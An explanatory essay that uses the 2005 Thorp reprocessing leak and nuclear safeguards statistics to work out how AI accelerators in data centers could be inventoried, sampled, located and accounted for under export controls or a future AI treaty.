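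About 83,000 liters escaped, three and a half times what the tank could hold. The Engineering X case study *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector* reports that the solution contained 22 tonnes of uranium and 160 kg of plutonium, or 20 significant quantities. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, gives 19 tonnes and 190 kg in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*. His plutonium figure is exactly 1% of his uranium figure, which suggests a rule of thumb, so 160 kg is probably the better estimate. All of the solution stayed inside the cell, and the leak injured nobody.

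The leak may have started as early as July 2004. It became much worse around 15 January 2005, and the operator found it on 20 April. According to Human Factors 101's *THORP (Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant)*, the plant's safety case assumed that staff would detect such a leak and recover the liquid within a few days.

The accounts did show the loss. Shipper/receiver differences normally stayed within 0.45% either way, according to figures from the operator's board of inquiry published in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International.

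| When the plant processed the fuel | Shipper/receiver difference | When staff had the figure |
|---|---|---|
| July–August 2004 | 0.59% | Around August 2004 |
| | 3.9% (final calculation) | 13 April 2005 |
| September 2004–January 2005 | 3% | 17 March 2005 |
| January–February 2005 | 9% | 14 April 2005 |

The 0.59% was only slightly outside the normal range, so it's understandable that nobody stopped the plant. The 3% was almost seven times the normal limit. Staff checked it independently and got the same result, but decided somebody must have made a mistake in a complicated calculation. Early figures for the next batch of fuel looked normal, which seemed to confirm this, and the plant kept running for another month. Senior operations managers didn't hear about the problem until there were three bad results in a row.

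By then the operator had ignored or missed several other warnings:

- A sample from the sump under the tanks contained 50 grams of uranium per liter on 28 August 2004. The computer link from the laboratory was down, so the laboratory faxed the result, and nobody entered it into the system until after the discovery of the leak.
- Samples from a neighboring sump contained uranium in November 2004 and February 2005. The board found no evidence that anyone acted on them.
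- The sump's level gauge gave more than 100 alarms in about eight months. It had a history of false ones, and staff investigated only two.
- On 15 January 2005 the level in the sump jumped by 8 cm and the cell warmed by 3°C. Operators didn't normally watch the cell's temperature.

The level gauge was reading normal when the camera finally showed the liquid. The gauge worked by air pressure, much like the dip tubes in a process tank, and its airflow was wrong. The US Department of Energy's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005) says earlier maintenance had probably caused the airflow fault.

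On 15 April the safety of the cell was already in serious doubt, and somebody asked for a camera inspection that weekend, with priority over production. The managers who had to arrange it didn't know why it was urgent and thought it was too much work for the shift, so they put it off, and it wasn't done until 19 April.

The board of inquiry blamed a "new plant" culture. Everyone it interviewed had believed that a leak of this size was impossible and that the paperwork had to be wrong. Yet a pipe elsewhere in Thorp had leaked for years, despite similar warnings, before staff discovered it in 1998. Greenpeace International's *Leak of Radioactive Liquor in the Feed Clarification Cell at BNG THORP* (2006), a critical review by the consulting engineer John Large, adds that staff sometimes finished the safeguards paperwork months after the fuel had gone through the whole plant, which would make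 the slow response in 2005 partly routine.

### Did near-real-time accountancy fail at Thorp?

Lyman thinks so. In 2001, officials from the operator, British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL), and from Euratom, the European safeguards authority, told an IAEA symposium that NRTA was "fully operational" at Thorp. After the leak, BNFL's review said the accountancy system was meant to provide overall balances, not to track material in near real time. Lyman calls the earlier claim a bluff. Euratom apparently had its own access to process data and ran its own tests, but Lyman found no sign that it noticed the loss either.

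This verdict is a little too harsh, given where the leak was. The solution escaped from the pipe leading into the accountancy tank, before the operator could measure it. If Thorp's running balance began with the measurement in that tank, as Tokai's did, the missing plutonium never entered the balance as a receipt, and even a perfect balance would have closed every time without showing the loss. Only a comparison with the amount that should have arrived could reveal it, and the shipper/receiver difference did. Most of Tokai's shortfall had gone undetected for the same reason.

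A comparison of tank volumes would probably have revealed the loss much sooner. At a 9% loss, a full 23,000-liter batch would arrive about 2,000 liters short. Software that compared each batch leaving the dissolver with the batch arriving in the accountancy tank should detect that shortfall within a day or two, even if the solution in the centrifuges made the comparison less exact. BNFL's review recommended a similar system to track nuclear material and promptly detect leaks or material in the wrong place.

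In some ways, the accident was easier to detect than a diversion would be. Nobody was trying to hide anything, the amount was very large, and the plutonium stayed in a cell with a sump, a gauge and sampling equipment. A diverter would try to avoid all of these conditions. In other ways it was harder, because staff were looking for leaks, not theft, and the inspectors had less reason to be suspicious than they would in a country they distrusted.

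The calculations earlier in this section give the chance that a statistic will cross a threshold, but inspectors detect a diversion only if they also take the alarm seriously. At Thorp, a statistic reached almost seven times its threshold, and people explained it away for a month. If inspectors have a 95% chance of getting an alarm and a 50% chance of taking it seriously, their chance of detecting a diversion is about 48%.

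### The case against relying on accountancy

Thorp's loss was 20 significant quantities, and critics doubt that inspectors could detect a loss of even one. In a 1990 paper that Lyman revisited 15 years later, Marvin Miller calculated that a yearly balance at Rokkasho could reliably detect only losses of 246 kg or more. He used the same 3.29 rule and 1% uncertainty as the example plant. His figure is lower than the example's 263 kg only because it implies a throughput of about 7,500 kg of plutonium a year instead of 8,000.

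For a time, the IAEA used a more lenient standard, the accountancy verification goal, which it based on what each plant's measurements could detect. It left this goal out of the criteria it issued in 1991. Some people described the change as a tightening of standards, but it did not improve the measurements, and Lyman suspects that it also hid an embarrassing weakness.

Miller named three improvements that could help detection: smaller measurement errors in the chemical process, weekly NRTA, and better measurements of plutonium in waste. Miller thought that weekly balances could let inspectors detect an abrupt loss of one significant quantity, which is 8 kg of plutonium. The example plant's five-day balance can detect about 13 kg, and this would fall to 8 kg if the operator reduced every measurement error by 40%. Because the inspectors would be testing 40 balances a year, they would have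 to accept about two false alarms a year. An abrupt loss of one significant quantity therefore seems detectable with good instruments, provided that the operator can estimate the in-process inventory well enough.

For a loss spread over the year, the errors would have to be about 34 times smaller. Lyman saw little sign of progress toward that by 2005. The IAEA's expected uncertainty for a reprocessing plant was the same as in 1990. New neutron counters worked well on clean, uniform material but much less well on contaminated waste.

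Lyman also argues that inspectors should accept more false alarms, because people put up with them at airports after the attacks of September 2001, and the theft of enough plutonium for a bomb would have far worse consequences. This is reasonable, but it wouldn't help very much. If the inspectors at the example plant accepted a 20% chance of a false alarm each year, the detectable loss would fall from 270 kg to about 204 kg. Even if they accepted a 50% chance, and so investigated an honest operator about every other year, it would still be 135 kg.

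More alarms would also mean more investigations, which can take years. In 2002 Euratom found an unacceptable amount of plutonium unaccounted for at Cadarache, a fuel plant in France. It took at least two years to accept the operator's explanation, which involved differences between measurements and poorly defined old material. In February 2005, an audit of Sellafield showed a MUF of 29.6 kg, more than three significant quantities. While solution was leaking onto the cell floor at Thorp, BNFL replied that nothing had left its plants and that its methods were recognized as best practice.

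### Can other safeguards fill the gap?

Supporters of safeguards at large plants answer that the material balance was never meant to detect diversion on its own. One of them, Lovett, by then a former IAEA official, spoke at an American Physical Society meeting in March 1990, and Physics and Society (1990) printed his talk as "International Safeguards for Reprocessing Can be Effective". Rokkasho's planners relied on the same reasoning when they added continuous monitoring, cameras and inspections. Somebody who takes 8 kg over a year has to get it out through thick shielding, past radiation detectors, and probably through a pipe that isn't on the drawings. Taking it slowly enough to escape statistical detection means doing this many times, which gives inspectors more chances to catch the physical removal.

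This is a strong argument, as an example from solution monitoring shows. Suppose somebody takes 8 kg of plutonium from the example plant's dissolved fuel over 200 days. That is 40 grams a day, or 20 liters of the 20,000 that pass through each day. During commissioning, Rokkasho's best tank instruments were accurate to about 10 liters in 20,000. If the solution passes between two such tanks, and all of each tank's measurement error is systematic, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 14 liters a day. Over the 200 days this adds up to 5.7 kg of plutonium, so the detectable loss is about 19 kg, which is still more than two significant quantities but far less than 270 kg.

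The calculation covers only one route, between two of the best-equipped tanks, under commissioning conditions. It also assumes that the diverter doesn't replace the missing solution. Adding 20 liters of nitric acid with a density of 1.1 kg per liter to solution with a density of 1.35 kg per liter would restore the volume and change the density by only about 0.02%, which a gauge is unlikely to show.

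Burr, Jones and Wangen (1994), in *Multivariate Diagnostics and Anomaly Detection for Nuclear Safeguards*, found that replacing lost solution with water can make the loss quicker to detect. They simulated three connected tanks and assumed that instruments measured the volume, density and chemical concentrations in each one every half hour. Their best test compared all of these readings with a computer model's predictions. If 0.1 liters an hour leaked from the last tank, the test took an average of 151 readings, or about three days, to raise an alarm. If somebody replaced the leaked solution with water, the test took only 81 readings, because the water also changed the density and the concentrations.

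But these results depend on frequent measurements of plutonium concentration, which Rokkasho's tank instruments don't provide. The false-alarm rate was also very high. Burr and colleagues set the tests to give one false alarm per 200 readings on average, or about one every four days, so an alarm after three days is weak evidence of a leak. Alarm times also varied widely, so a leak that inspectors would usually find quickly could occasionally go unnoticed for much longer. One of the tests took longer to respond to some small leaks than to raise a false alarm when there was no leak.

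Monitoring more tanks can also make a loss from any one of them harder to detect, because inspectors have to raise the threshold for every comparison to keep false alarms down. In one run, Burr and colleagues tested only the volume in the leaking tank, and this test did better than the ones that used all the data. But inspectors wouldn't know in advance which tank to choose. Monitoring many tanks gives them a good chance of noticing a loss concentrated in one place, but a diverter can exploit the higher thresholds by taking a little from each of many tanks, much as Avenhaus and Jaech's diverter spreads the loss over many balance periods.

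Cameras and inspectors are harder still to include in the calculation. If accountancy has a 6% chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg and surveillance independently has a 90% chance, together they have a 90.6% chance. Nearly all of the assurance comes from the surveillance figure, which is somebody's judgment. A camera system has no equivalent of σMUF, because the chance that it works depends on what the diverter tries.

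An average chance of detection would be misleading. If a plant has ten possible diversion routes and inspectors watch nine of them perfectly, a diverter who picks a route at random has a 90% chance of being caught. But a diverter who knows about the tenth route will use it, leaving only the material balance, which has a 6% chance of detecting the loss. The strength of the system therefore depends on how sure the inspectors are that they have found every route.

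Inspectors can't be completely sure of a plant's design. Johnson and Ehinger write that it was impossible to check every relevant design feature at Rokkasho. The IAEA checked all of the most important features and a random sample of the others, with the lowest sampling rate for the least important. Inspectors traced critical pipes and rechecked a random selection of cells just before workers sealed them. They also recorded the layout with a laser scanner so that they could look for changes later. But the scanner still needed modification before anyone could take it back into contaminated areas, and some pipes were very difficult to recheck. According to Johnson and Ehinger, the biggest challenge was making sure that nobody changed anything after the inspection.

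Lyman also objects that the system's record in Japan may be a poor guide to how it would work in a state that had decided to divert plutonium. The people who designed safeguards for Rokkasho described open and full cooperation among the operator, the state and the IAEA as the most important factor in the safeguards' success, and a diverting state might cooperate much less. But such a state would have to appear cooperative, and a sudden refusal to let inspectors see something would itself be a warning.

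Adding up separate safeguards also assumes that they fail independently. At Thorp, there were at least five signs of the leak: the balance, the sump samples, the level alarms, the jump in the level and the rise in temperature. If staff had had an independent 50% chance of acting on each sign, they would have had a 97% chance of acting on at least one. They acted on none for months, because they believed the plant couldn't leak and so dismissed or neglected them all. A similar belief among inspectors, such as that a friendly state would never divert plutonium, could weaken every safeguard at once.

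Trials could give better estimates. The operator might move a known amount of solution to an unexpected tank, telling only a few IAEA officials, and see how long the inspectors took to find it. This would test the instruments, software and people together, which neither σMUF nor a count of cameras can do. A few such trials wouldn't give a precise probability of detection, and they couldn't cover routes that nobody had thought of.

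## Could the accelerators in a data center be kept on a running balance?

Plutonium is hard to account for mainly because operators have to measure it, whereas accelerators, the chips that run the calculations of AI models, can be counted. Each accelerator remains a solid object with a serial number from the factory to the scrapyard, so item accounting is enough at every stage.

The US government restricts exports of the best accelerators to China and wants to know whether buyers pass them on. Some researchers want countries to be able to check one another's stocks under a future treaty on AI. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, sketched how a hypothetical agreement might work. Each state would tell an international organization the location, specifications and identity number of every cutting-edge AI chip on its territory, and keep the list up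 to date. It would also report the machines that make the chips. Data-center-quality chips would be allowed only in factories, data centers, storage sites and destruction facilities, or briefly in transit between them. Baker presented the scheme to show that nuclear methods could be adapted to chips, not as a policy recommendation.

### One line for every serial number

For accelerators, the material balance area would be a data hall, a large room or building full of servers. Its operator can use the same equation as a reprocessing plant, with whole numbers instead of kilograms:

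$$
\text{missing} = B + R - S - E
$$

$B$ is the number of accelerators in the hall at the start of the month. $R$ is the number received, including new ones, transfers from other sites and returns from repair. $S$ is the number sent to another site, to the maker or for destruction, and $E$ is the number the operator finds at the end of the month.

The equation needs no term for failures, because a broken accelerator stays on the books until it leaves the building, as does a spare on a shelf. When an accelerator fails or a spare is put into use, the operator only changes its status, from "installed" to "failed" or from "spare" to "installed".

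Totals alone aren't enough, because one missing accelerator and one unlisted accelerator would cancel out. The operator therefore has to do the same calculation for each serial number $i$:

$$
m_i = b_i + r_i - s_i - e_i
$$

Each term is normally 0 or 1. An accelerator that stays in the hall all month has $b_i$ = 1 and $e_i$ = 1, so $m_i$ = 0. If it disappears, $m_i$ = 1. If one turns up without paperwork, $m_i$ = −1. If somebody swaps three accelerators for three others, the total stays at zero, but six serial numbers no longer balance.

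Suppose a hall has 100,000 installed accelerators and 0.5% of them fail each month, or about 6% a year. The actual rate would depend on the accelerators' model and age, the cooling, and what the operator counts as a failure.

| Status | Start of month | Changes | End of month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed | 100,000 | 500 fail and 500 spares replace them | 100,000 |
| Spare | 1,500 | 450 arrive from the maker and 500 go into servers | 1,450 |
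| Failed, waiting to leave | 100 | 500 fail, 430 go back to the maker and 40 go for destruction | 130 |
| Total | 101,600 | 450 arrive and 470 leave | 101,580 |

The book inventory is 101,600 + 450 − 470 = 101,580. If the operator finds exactly those 101,580 serial numbers, nothing is missing.

An operator can close a balance like this much faster than one for plutonium. The operator can read the serial numbers of installed accelerators over the network within minutes, and staff can scan the labels of the rest, so a daily balance is realistic. The operator still needs a cut-off time, so that staff don't count a pallet twice when it is moving between halls.

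The operator also has to decide what counts as one item. In many servers, several accelerators share a board, and technicians replace the whole board when one accelerator fails. Unless the records link each accelerator to its board and each board to its server, one repair will produce several mismatches.

### Why an honest balance comes to zero

In a data hall, as in any area that holds only items, an honest operator expects the balance for every serial number to be zero. Any other result means somebody recorded a movement wrongly, misidentified an accelerator or removed one.

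σMUF therefore has no direct counterpart. The example plant's yearly balance had an uncertainty of 1%. In the hall, 1% would be 1,000 accelerators, but there is no reason to tolerate that, because inspectors can name each missing accelerator and ask where it is. With plutonium, they can't name the missing grams.

Honest mistakes will still happen. The month in the table involves about 1,900 records: 450 arrivals, 500 failures, 500 installations and 470 departures. If staff get 1% of them wrong, there will be about 19 mismatches, which is a manageable number to clear up each month. If the operator lets them accumulate, there will be about 230 by the end of the year, and a thief could hide a few dozen removals among them. Inspectors would be wise to set a deadline for explaining each mismatch instead of allowing a certain number to go unexplained.

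### How replacements could hide removals

A balance can also come to zero because the records are false. Suppose the operator wants to remove about 1,000 working accelerators over a year. Each month it records 583 failures instead of the actual 500, orders 83 extra replacements, and reports that it sent the 83 supposedly failed accelerators for destruction. At the end of the year, the records account for every serial number even though about 1,000 working accelerators have been removed.

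Inspectors could look for this in the failure rate. The hall should have 6,000 failures a year, and if they occur independently, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 77 (the square root of 6,000). An extra 1,000 would be glaring. But nobody knows the true rate that well. A bad production batch or a cooling fault could change it by more than a few percent. If inspectors know the expected rate only to within 10%, that adds an uncertainty of 600, and the combined standard deviation is

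$$
\sqrt{600^2 + 77^2} \approx 605
$$

With a 5% false-alarm rate, the threshold is 1.645 × 605, or about 995 extra failures. An operator who removed 1,000 accelerators would have about a 50% chance of escaping notice. The loss would have to be about 2,000, or 2% of the hall, for a 95% chance of detection. This is the same problem as with plutonium, except that the uncertainty is in the failure rate instead of the calibration. Checking the failure rate more often won't help.

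Unlike plutonium inspectors, accelerator inspectors can check individual items. When the operator reports returning 430 accelerators to the maker, the maker should report receiving the same 430 serial numbers. This is a shipper/receiver comparison, except that the difference should be exactly zero. The maker would also have to test what arrives, since the box might hold an older chip or a dummy with a copied label.

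Dead accelerators are a particular problem because many can't respond to an electronic identity check. Somebody could move the label from a working accelerator to a dead one, send the dead one back and keep the working one. Inspectors would need physical marks that are hard to copy or transfer. They would also want to know whether a supposedly dead accelerator is dead, since a workshop elsewhere might be able to repair it.

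Accelerators sent for destruction need the closest attention, because no maker receives them at the other end. Baker suggests that inspectors watch the destruction or leave cameras running. The alternative is to store old chips until they are obsolete, which avoids having to prove that they were destroyed. If the example hall stored all 470 accelerators that leave it each month, it would have about 17,000 in storage after three years, and somebody would have to find space for them, guard them and count them.

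### Checking the hall by sampling

An inspector who doesn't trust the operator's list has to look at actual accelerators. Checking all 100,000 would be slow, so Baker proposes choosing serial numbers at random, having the operator provide access to those accelerators and seeing whether they are there. The formula for choosing tanks at a reprocessing plant works here as well. For a 95% chance of finding at least one missing or fake accelerator, it gives these sample sizes:

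| Missing or fake, out of 100,000 | Accelerators to check |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 299 |
| 100 | about 2,950 |
| 10 | about 25,900 |
| 1 | 95,000 |

Baker gives a slightly more cautious formula, which assumes that inspectors might pick the same chip twice. With 100 chips missing, the required sample is about 2,995 chips instead of 2,950.

The sample size depends mainly on the proportion missing. In a hall of a million accelerators, finding at least one of 1,000 that are missing would take about 2,990 checks, ten times as many as in the smaller hall. The formula assumes that inspectors recognize every fake they check. If they recognize only half, the sample has to be about twice as large.

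Small checks can be effective if they are repeated every month. If 100 accelerators are missing, a check of 299 has only a 26% chance of finding that at least one is gone. After 12 monthly checks with new random choices, the chance is about 97%. If a thief instead takes 100 a month, 400 are missing by the fourth check, and the inspectors' overall chance of having detected a loss has reached 95%. Someone who diverts plutonium slowly can keep the loss within the systematic measurement error for a whole year, but each new check of the accelerators can detect thefts from any earlier month.

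This applies only to accelerators that the operator still lists as present. Sampling in the hall will not find accelerators that the operator has written off as destroyed, because they are no longer on the list. The checks on returns and destruction therefore matter as much as the checks in the hall.

Inspectors also have to check for accelerators that aren't on the list. They can pick server slots at random and see whether the accelerators in them are listed. Baker adds checks of rooms that supposedly contain no chips, of the building's design for hidden rooms, and of anything that leaves during the inspection. Otherwise, staff could carry accelerators from room to room ahead of the inspectors.

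The operator must hand over its list before it learns which serial numbers the inspectors have chosen, for the same reason that a plant declares its tank contents first. The operator could still claim that it has just shipped the chosen accelerators elsewhere, so Baker suggests a minimum period between receiving chips and sending them on.

The computing time lost depends on how many chips each check puts out of use, and for how long. In a rough estimate of global costs, Baker assumed that examining one chip would put 100 out of use for a day. At that rate, 299 checks a month would use up about 1% of the example hall's computing time, but 2,950 would use up nearly 10%, which few operators would accept. The loss would be much smaller if an inspector could read a label and run an electronic identity check while the server keeps working.

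### Identity, location and seals

Electronic identity checks rely on a secret key inside the chip. The inspector sends a random number, the chip uses the key to calculate a signature, and the inspector checks the signature against the record the maker created when it produced the chip. A chip with only a copied label would fail because it lacks the key. Nvidia, the largest maker of accelerators, has put such keys in its data-center chips since its H100 generation, so that customers can check that a chip is genuine before sending it confidential data. But nobody designed this system to withstand a state that owns the chip and can try to extract the key in a laboratory.

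The same exchange can show roughly where a chip is. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a correct reply within 10 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 3,000 km there and back. The chip is therefore within 1,500 km of the server, which rules out mainland China. Someone can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer, as long as the key is still inside the chip.

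A location check can often identify the country a chip is in, but not the particular hall. It also works only with chips that are switched on. In the example hall, 1,580 spare and failed accelerators wouldn't respond at the end of the month. An inspector couldn't tell from the check whether they had been stolen, so staff would still need to scan them by hand.

Seals would work well for these shelves. If the seal on a storeroom is intact, inspectors can accept the previous count, as they do for plutonium canisters. Seals would be less convenient on the servers. If the hall has 72 accelerators to a rack, as in one common Nvidia design, it has about 1,390 racks, and 500 randomly scattered failures a month would force technicians to open roughly 30% of them. Seals could still exempt the other 70% from checking.

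Electronic checks, seals and random inspections would work well together, because a weakness in one is unlikely to defeat the others. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, outlines ways to verify AI agreements that they consider workable even under pessimistic technical and political assumptions. They expect severe political difficulties with detailed rules for mobile devices in sensitive areas such as weapons. A data hall is a much easier case, since its accelerators stay in one building.

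### What exists at the end of 2026

The nearest thing to a running inventory across many sites is Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as a tool for customers to monitor their chips' performance across data centers, and it could also indicate which country the chips were in. At first Nvidia wouldn't say whether the software could prevent smuggling. A year later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that it was meant to help detect and prevent smuggling, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026). He added that some customers or countries might not accept it.

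On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that the software would become mandatory for "neocloud" customers outside the United States, meaning companies that specialize in renting out AI computing power. Faisal (2026) writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the software can track processors for US government audits. It could supply the daily list of installed accelerators, but it runs on equipment that the customer controls. At Rokkasho, inspectors needed enclosures, signatures and independent gauges before they could trust shared equipment. A customer that wants to move accelerators secretly has the same motive to interfere with the software, so the list would still need physical checks.

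Congress may soon require something similar. The Chip Security Act would direct the US Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed to attach it and two other export-control bills to the annual defense bill. The measure was not yet law as of 4 December, but it has a good chance because Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) had already described the three bills as set to join the defense bill.

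The act's practical requirements are still undecided. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which would let the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the approved destination. The department would have up to a year after the act became law to impose the requirement. Other options are location signals from the chip and statements from the company, according to *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026). These options differ greatly in strength, and a company's statement on its own is an unverified operator declaration.

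Rehman, a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, rightly objects that periodic inspections need not be random or at short notice, so a company could move things before the inspectors arrived. The IAEA switched to random inspections at short notice at Tokai, and Baker recommends them for chips. The quoted wording would neither prevent the Commerce Department from doing the same nor require it to.

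In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do the tracking. Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond when reporters asked about Foster's account. Its decision to require Fleet Intelligence suggests that tracking ordinary, cooperative customers is feasible, but doesn't show whether the tracking would withstand a determined attack, which is what matters for smuggling.

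Even a strict version of the act would be an export control, not a treaty. The quoted text covers chips in foreign countries, so it would create no inventory of accelerators in the United States. The data would go to the American side. China's embassy has condemned the three bills as damaging to global supply chains, and China would be very unlikely to accept an American company's software as a neutral record. An agreement between the two countries would need a system that neither controls, like the IAEA's.

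Such a system has so far only been proposed. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines what each of the IAEA's tools could offer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to stop the development of superintelligent AI, has drafted a full treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

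### How many missing accelerators would matter?

Plutonium inspectors have a target of 8 kg, which critics dispute, but no such figure exists for accelerators. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes many of the numbers in its draft treaty as guesses that need further study. It suggests that the treaty might leave such details to be settled separately, as they were for nuclear safeguards.

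This is difficult partly because accelerators have no critical mass. A smaller number can do the same work if it runs for longer, so 10,000 of them running for a year are roughly equivalent to 120,000 running for a month. Newer accelerators also do more than older ones. Baker also notes that a limit on computing power would have to change as better algorithms reduced the amount needed. A goal fixed in 2026 could be far too lenient a few years later.

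For the cost estimate, Baker assumed that a serious violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year. Google trained PaLM, a 2022 language model, on about 6,000 chips for two months. That is equivalent to about 1,000 chips for a year, a tenth of Baker's lower figure.

The number of accelerators inspectors must check depends heavily on the size of the loss they aim to detect. If the goal is to detect a loss of 10,000 accelerators, inspectors in the example hall need to check only 29 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If the goal is to detect a loss of 100, they need to check 2,950. Until governments agree on a goal, nobody can judge whether an inspection plan checks too few accelerators or too many.

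A goal would have to apply to a whole country, because a state could take a few accelerators from each of many halls. Suppose it has 100 halls like the example and takes 100 accelerators from each, or 10,000 in all. Inspectors would need 2,950 checks in any one hall to have a 95% chance of finding a loss there. If they draw one random sample from the national list of 10 million, they need only about 3,000 checks altogether for the same chance of finding a loss, an average of 30 per hall. Spreading the loss over many halls therefore doesn't make it harder to detect with a national sample, unlike spreading a plutonium loss over several areas.

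Inspections on this scale look affordable. Baker estimated that, even with 2.5 billion chips in the world, examining 58,000 to 580,000 a year would give a 90% chance of detecting a violation of the assumed size. For comparison, Baker estimated that the IAEA examines perhaps 140,000 nuclear items a year. Baker stresses that these calculations are very rough, and they leave out the cost of finding chips that aren't on any list.

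### Chips that never reach the list

Even a perfect balance for one hall would not account for accelerators in an undeclared building. Nuclear history suggests that cheating is more likely at undeclared sites. Baker found no case in which a state had tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards, although Iraq and Yugoslavia had planned to. Safeguards repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities, and in Syria, North Korea and Iran the IAEA learned about them mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies. Good accounting may have deterred diversion from declared plants, but states that wanted weapons also had good reason to build secretly elsewhere.

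Smuggling shows the same weakness with accelerators. Huang told senators he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. He believes the diversion happens after Nvidia sells the chips to manufacturers that build computers for data centers and cloud providers. In November the US government blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer, over concerns that it helped transfer chips to China illegally. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s Nvidia comeback tour takes him to a hostile Congress* (2026) adds that Bloomberg had reported that Blackwell chips, Nvidia's restricted advanced model, were in a Chinese data center with ties to Megaspeed. Nvidia denies letting anyone evade the controls.

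The amounts may be large. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with illegally transferring servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion to China, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (2026). If all of that were servers, at an assumed $40,000 per accelerator, it would be about 62,500 accelerators, well over half of the example hall. These are allegations and the conversion is crude, but a single case of that size would exceed the lower end of Baker's range for a serious violation.

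If smugglers divert a server before it reaches a declared hall, that hall never records a receipt, and its balance closes perfectly without it. The leak at Thorp escaped the process balance in the same way, and it was the shipper/receiver difference that showed the loss. The equivalent comparison for accelerators starts with what the factories made:

$$
\text{unlocated} = \text{made} - \text{at declared sites} - \text{in declared transit} - \text{destroyed}
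$$

Suppose factories make a million accelerators in the first year of a registry. Of these, 940,000 are listed at declared sites, 50,000 are in declared transit, and inspectors have watched the destruction of 5,000. The remaining 5,000 have not been located. Each has a serial number, so inspectors can use the registry to find which company last recorded it. If 4,000 of the 5,000 went through the same reseller, inspectors can start with that reseller.

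Matching factory records against data center lists is the best reply to the objection about undeclared sites. Baker points out that the supply chain for high-end chips is highly concentrated, and that leading manufacturers such as TSMC, Samsung, Intel and SMIC each reported fewer than 20 modern factories. A few dozen factories are easier to watch than every warehouse that could hold a server. But the matching works only if every company between the factory and the data center reports each transfer, including the resellers and computer manufacturers in Huang's account. A dishonest reseller could invent a data center and submit a plausible list for it, so someone has to visit the reported data centers.

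The factory's figures also need checking. A factory cuts many chips from each silicon wafer and discards the defective ones. If it declares that 70% are good when 75% are, it has about 71,000 undeclared accelerators for every million it reports. Baker suggests installing instruments on the production machines, monitoring the factory's purchases of materials and checking everything that leaves the site. To find secret factories, inspectors would look at satellite images and at the sales of companies that supply chip-making equipment. Inspectors therefore avoid much of the difficulty in the data hall but face it at the factory, where they again have to judge whether a percentage is believable.

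The accelerators that companies have already sold are even harder to account for. A new registry needs an opening inventory, and nobody will find every accelerator. If factories had made 10 million accelerators and the first worldwide count found 9.6 million, the remaining 400,000 might be in landfill, in forgotten storerooms or in a secret data center. The gap would matter less as those models became outdated, but that could take years.

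Inspectors would also have to look for undeclared sites directly. Making weapons-grade uranium in centrifuges scatters particles that inspectors can detect some distance away, and Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI. A secret site with 100,000 accelerators would still be hard to hide from satellites or a grid operator, because it would use 150 megawatts, at roughly 1.5 kilowatts per accelerator including cooling. But a site with 1,000 would use only 1.5 megawatts and could fit inside an ordinary factory. Baker would add monitoring of equipment purchases, inspections of suspicious places and tips from insiders. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which Baker wrote with colleagues, gives them a larger role. Some of its six layers of verification depend on personnel, and it covers whistleblower programs as well as methods built into chips and outside them.

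Baker counts at least five layers of defense against a serious attempt to use many chips at undeclared locations, and tentatively considers the whole system highly reliable. That judgment seems reasonable for a loss of tens of thousands of accelerators, if states let inspectors into their chip factories as well as their data centers. No international organization has that access now. Without it, a registry could cover only the makers and buyers that choose to cooperate, and smugglers would keep using the rest.

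## Could the use of the accelerators be balanced too?

Even if a registry covered every accelerator and the balance for every serial number came to zero, inspectors would know where the accelerators were but not what they were computing. Plutonium has to leave its declared path before anyone can make a weapon from it, so inspectors are right to look for missing kilograms. But an accelerator can train a forbidden model without leaving its rack, and counting accelerators would not reveal this.

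*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) starts from the problem that permitted and forbidden training runs need the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. Shavit compares this with uranium enrichment, where the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or, if the operator runs them longer and in a different configuration, weapons material. Inspectors can check a limit on how many accelerators a country owns by counting chips, but to check a rule about training, they also have to account for how the accelerators are used over time.

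### Counting chip-hours

A chip-hour is one accelerator for one hour, the unit in which the industry usually bills its customers. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a method called compute accounting. Inspectors add up the uses that the operator has declared and they have checked, then see whether enough computing is left over for a violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* works out several ways to do this. Written like a material balance, it becomes

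$$
\text{unexplained} = \text{available} - \text{declared work} - \text{idle} - \text{downtime}
$$

Here are made-up figures for ten days in the hall with 100,000 installed accelerators:

| | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Available (100,000 × 24 × 10) | 24,000,000 |
| Declared training | 13,500,000 |
| Declared inference (running finished models for users) | 7,600,000 |
| Idle | 1,700,000 |
| Downtime | 900,000 |
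| Unexplained | 300,000 |

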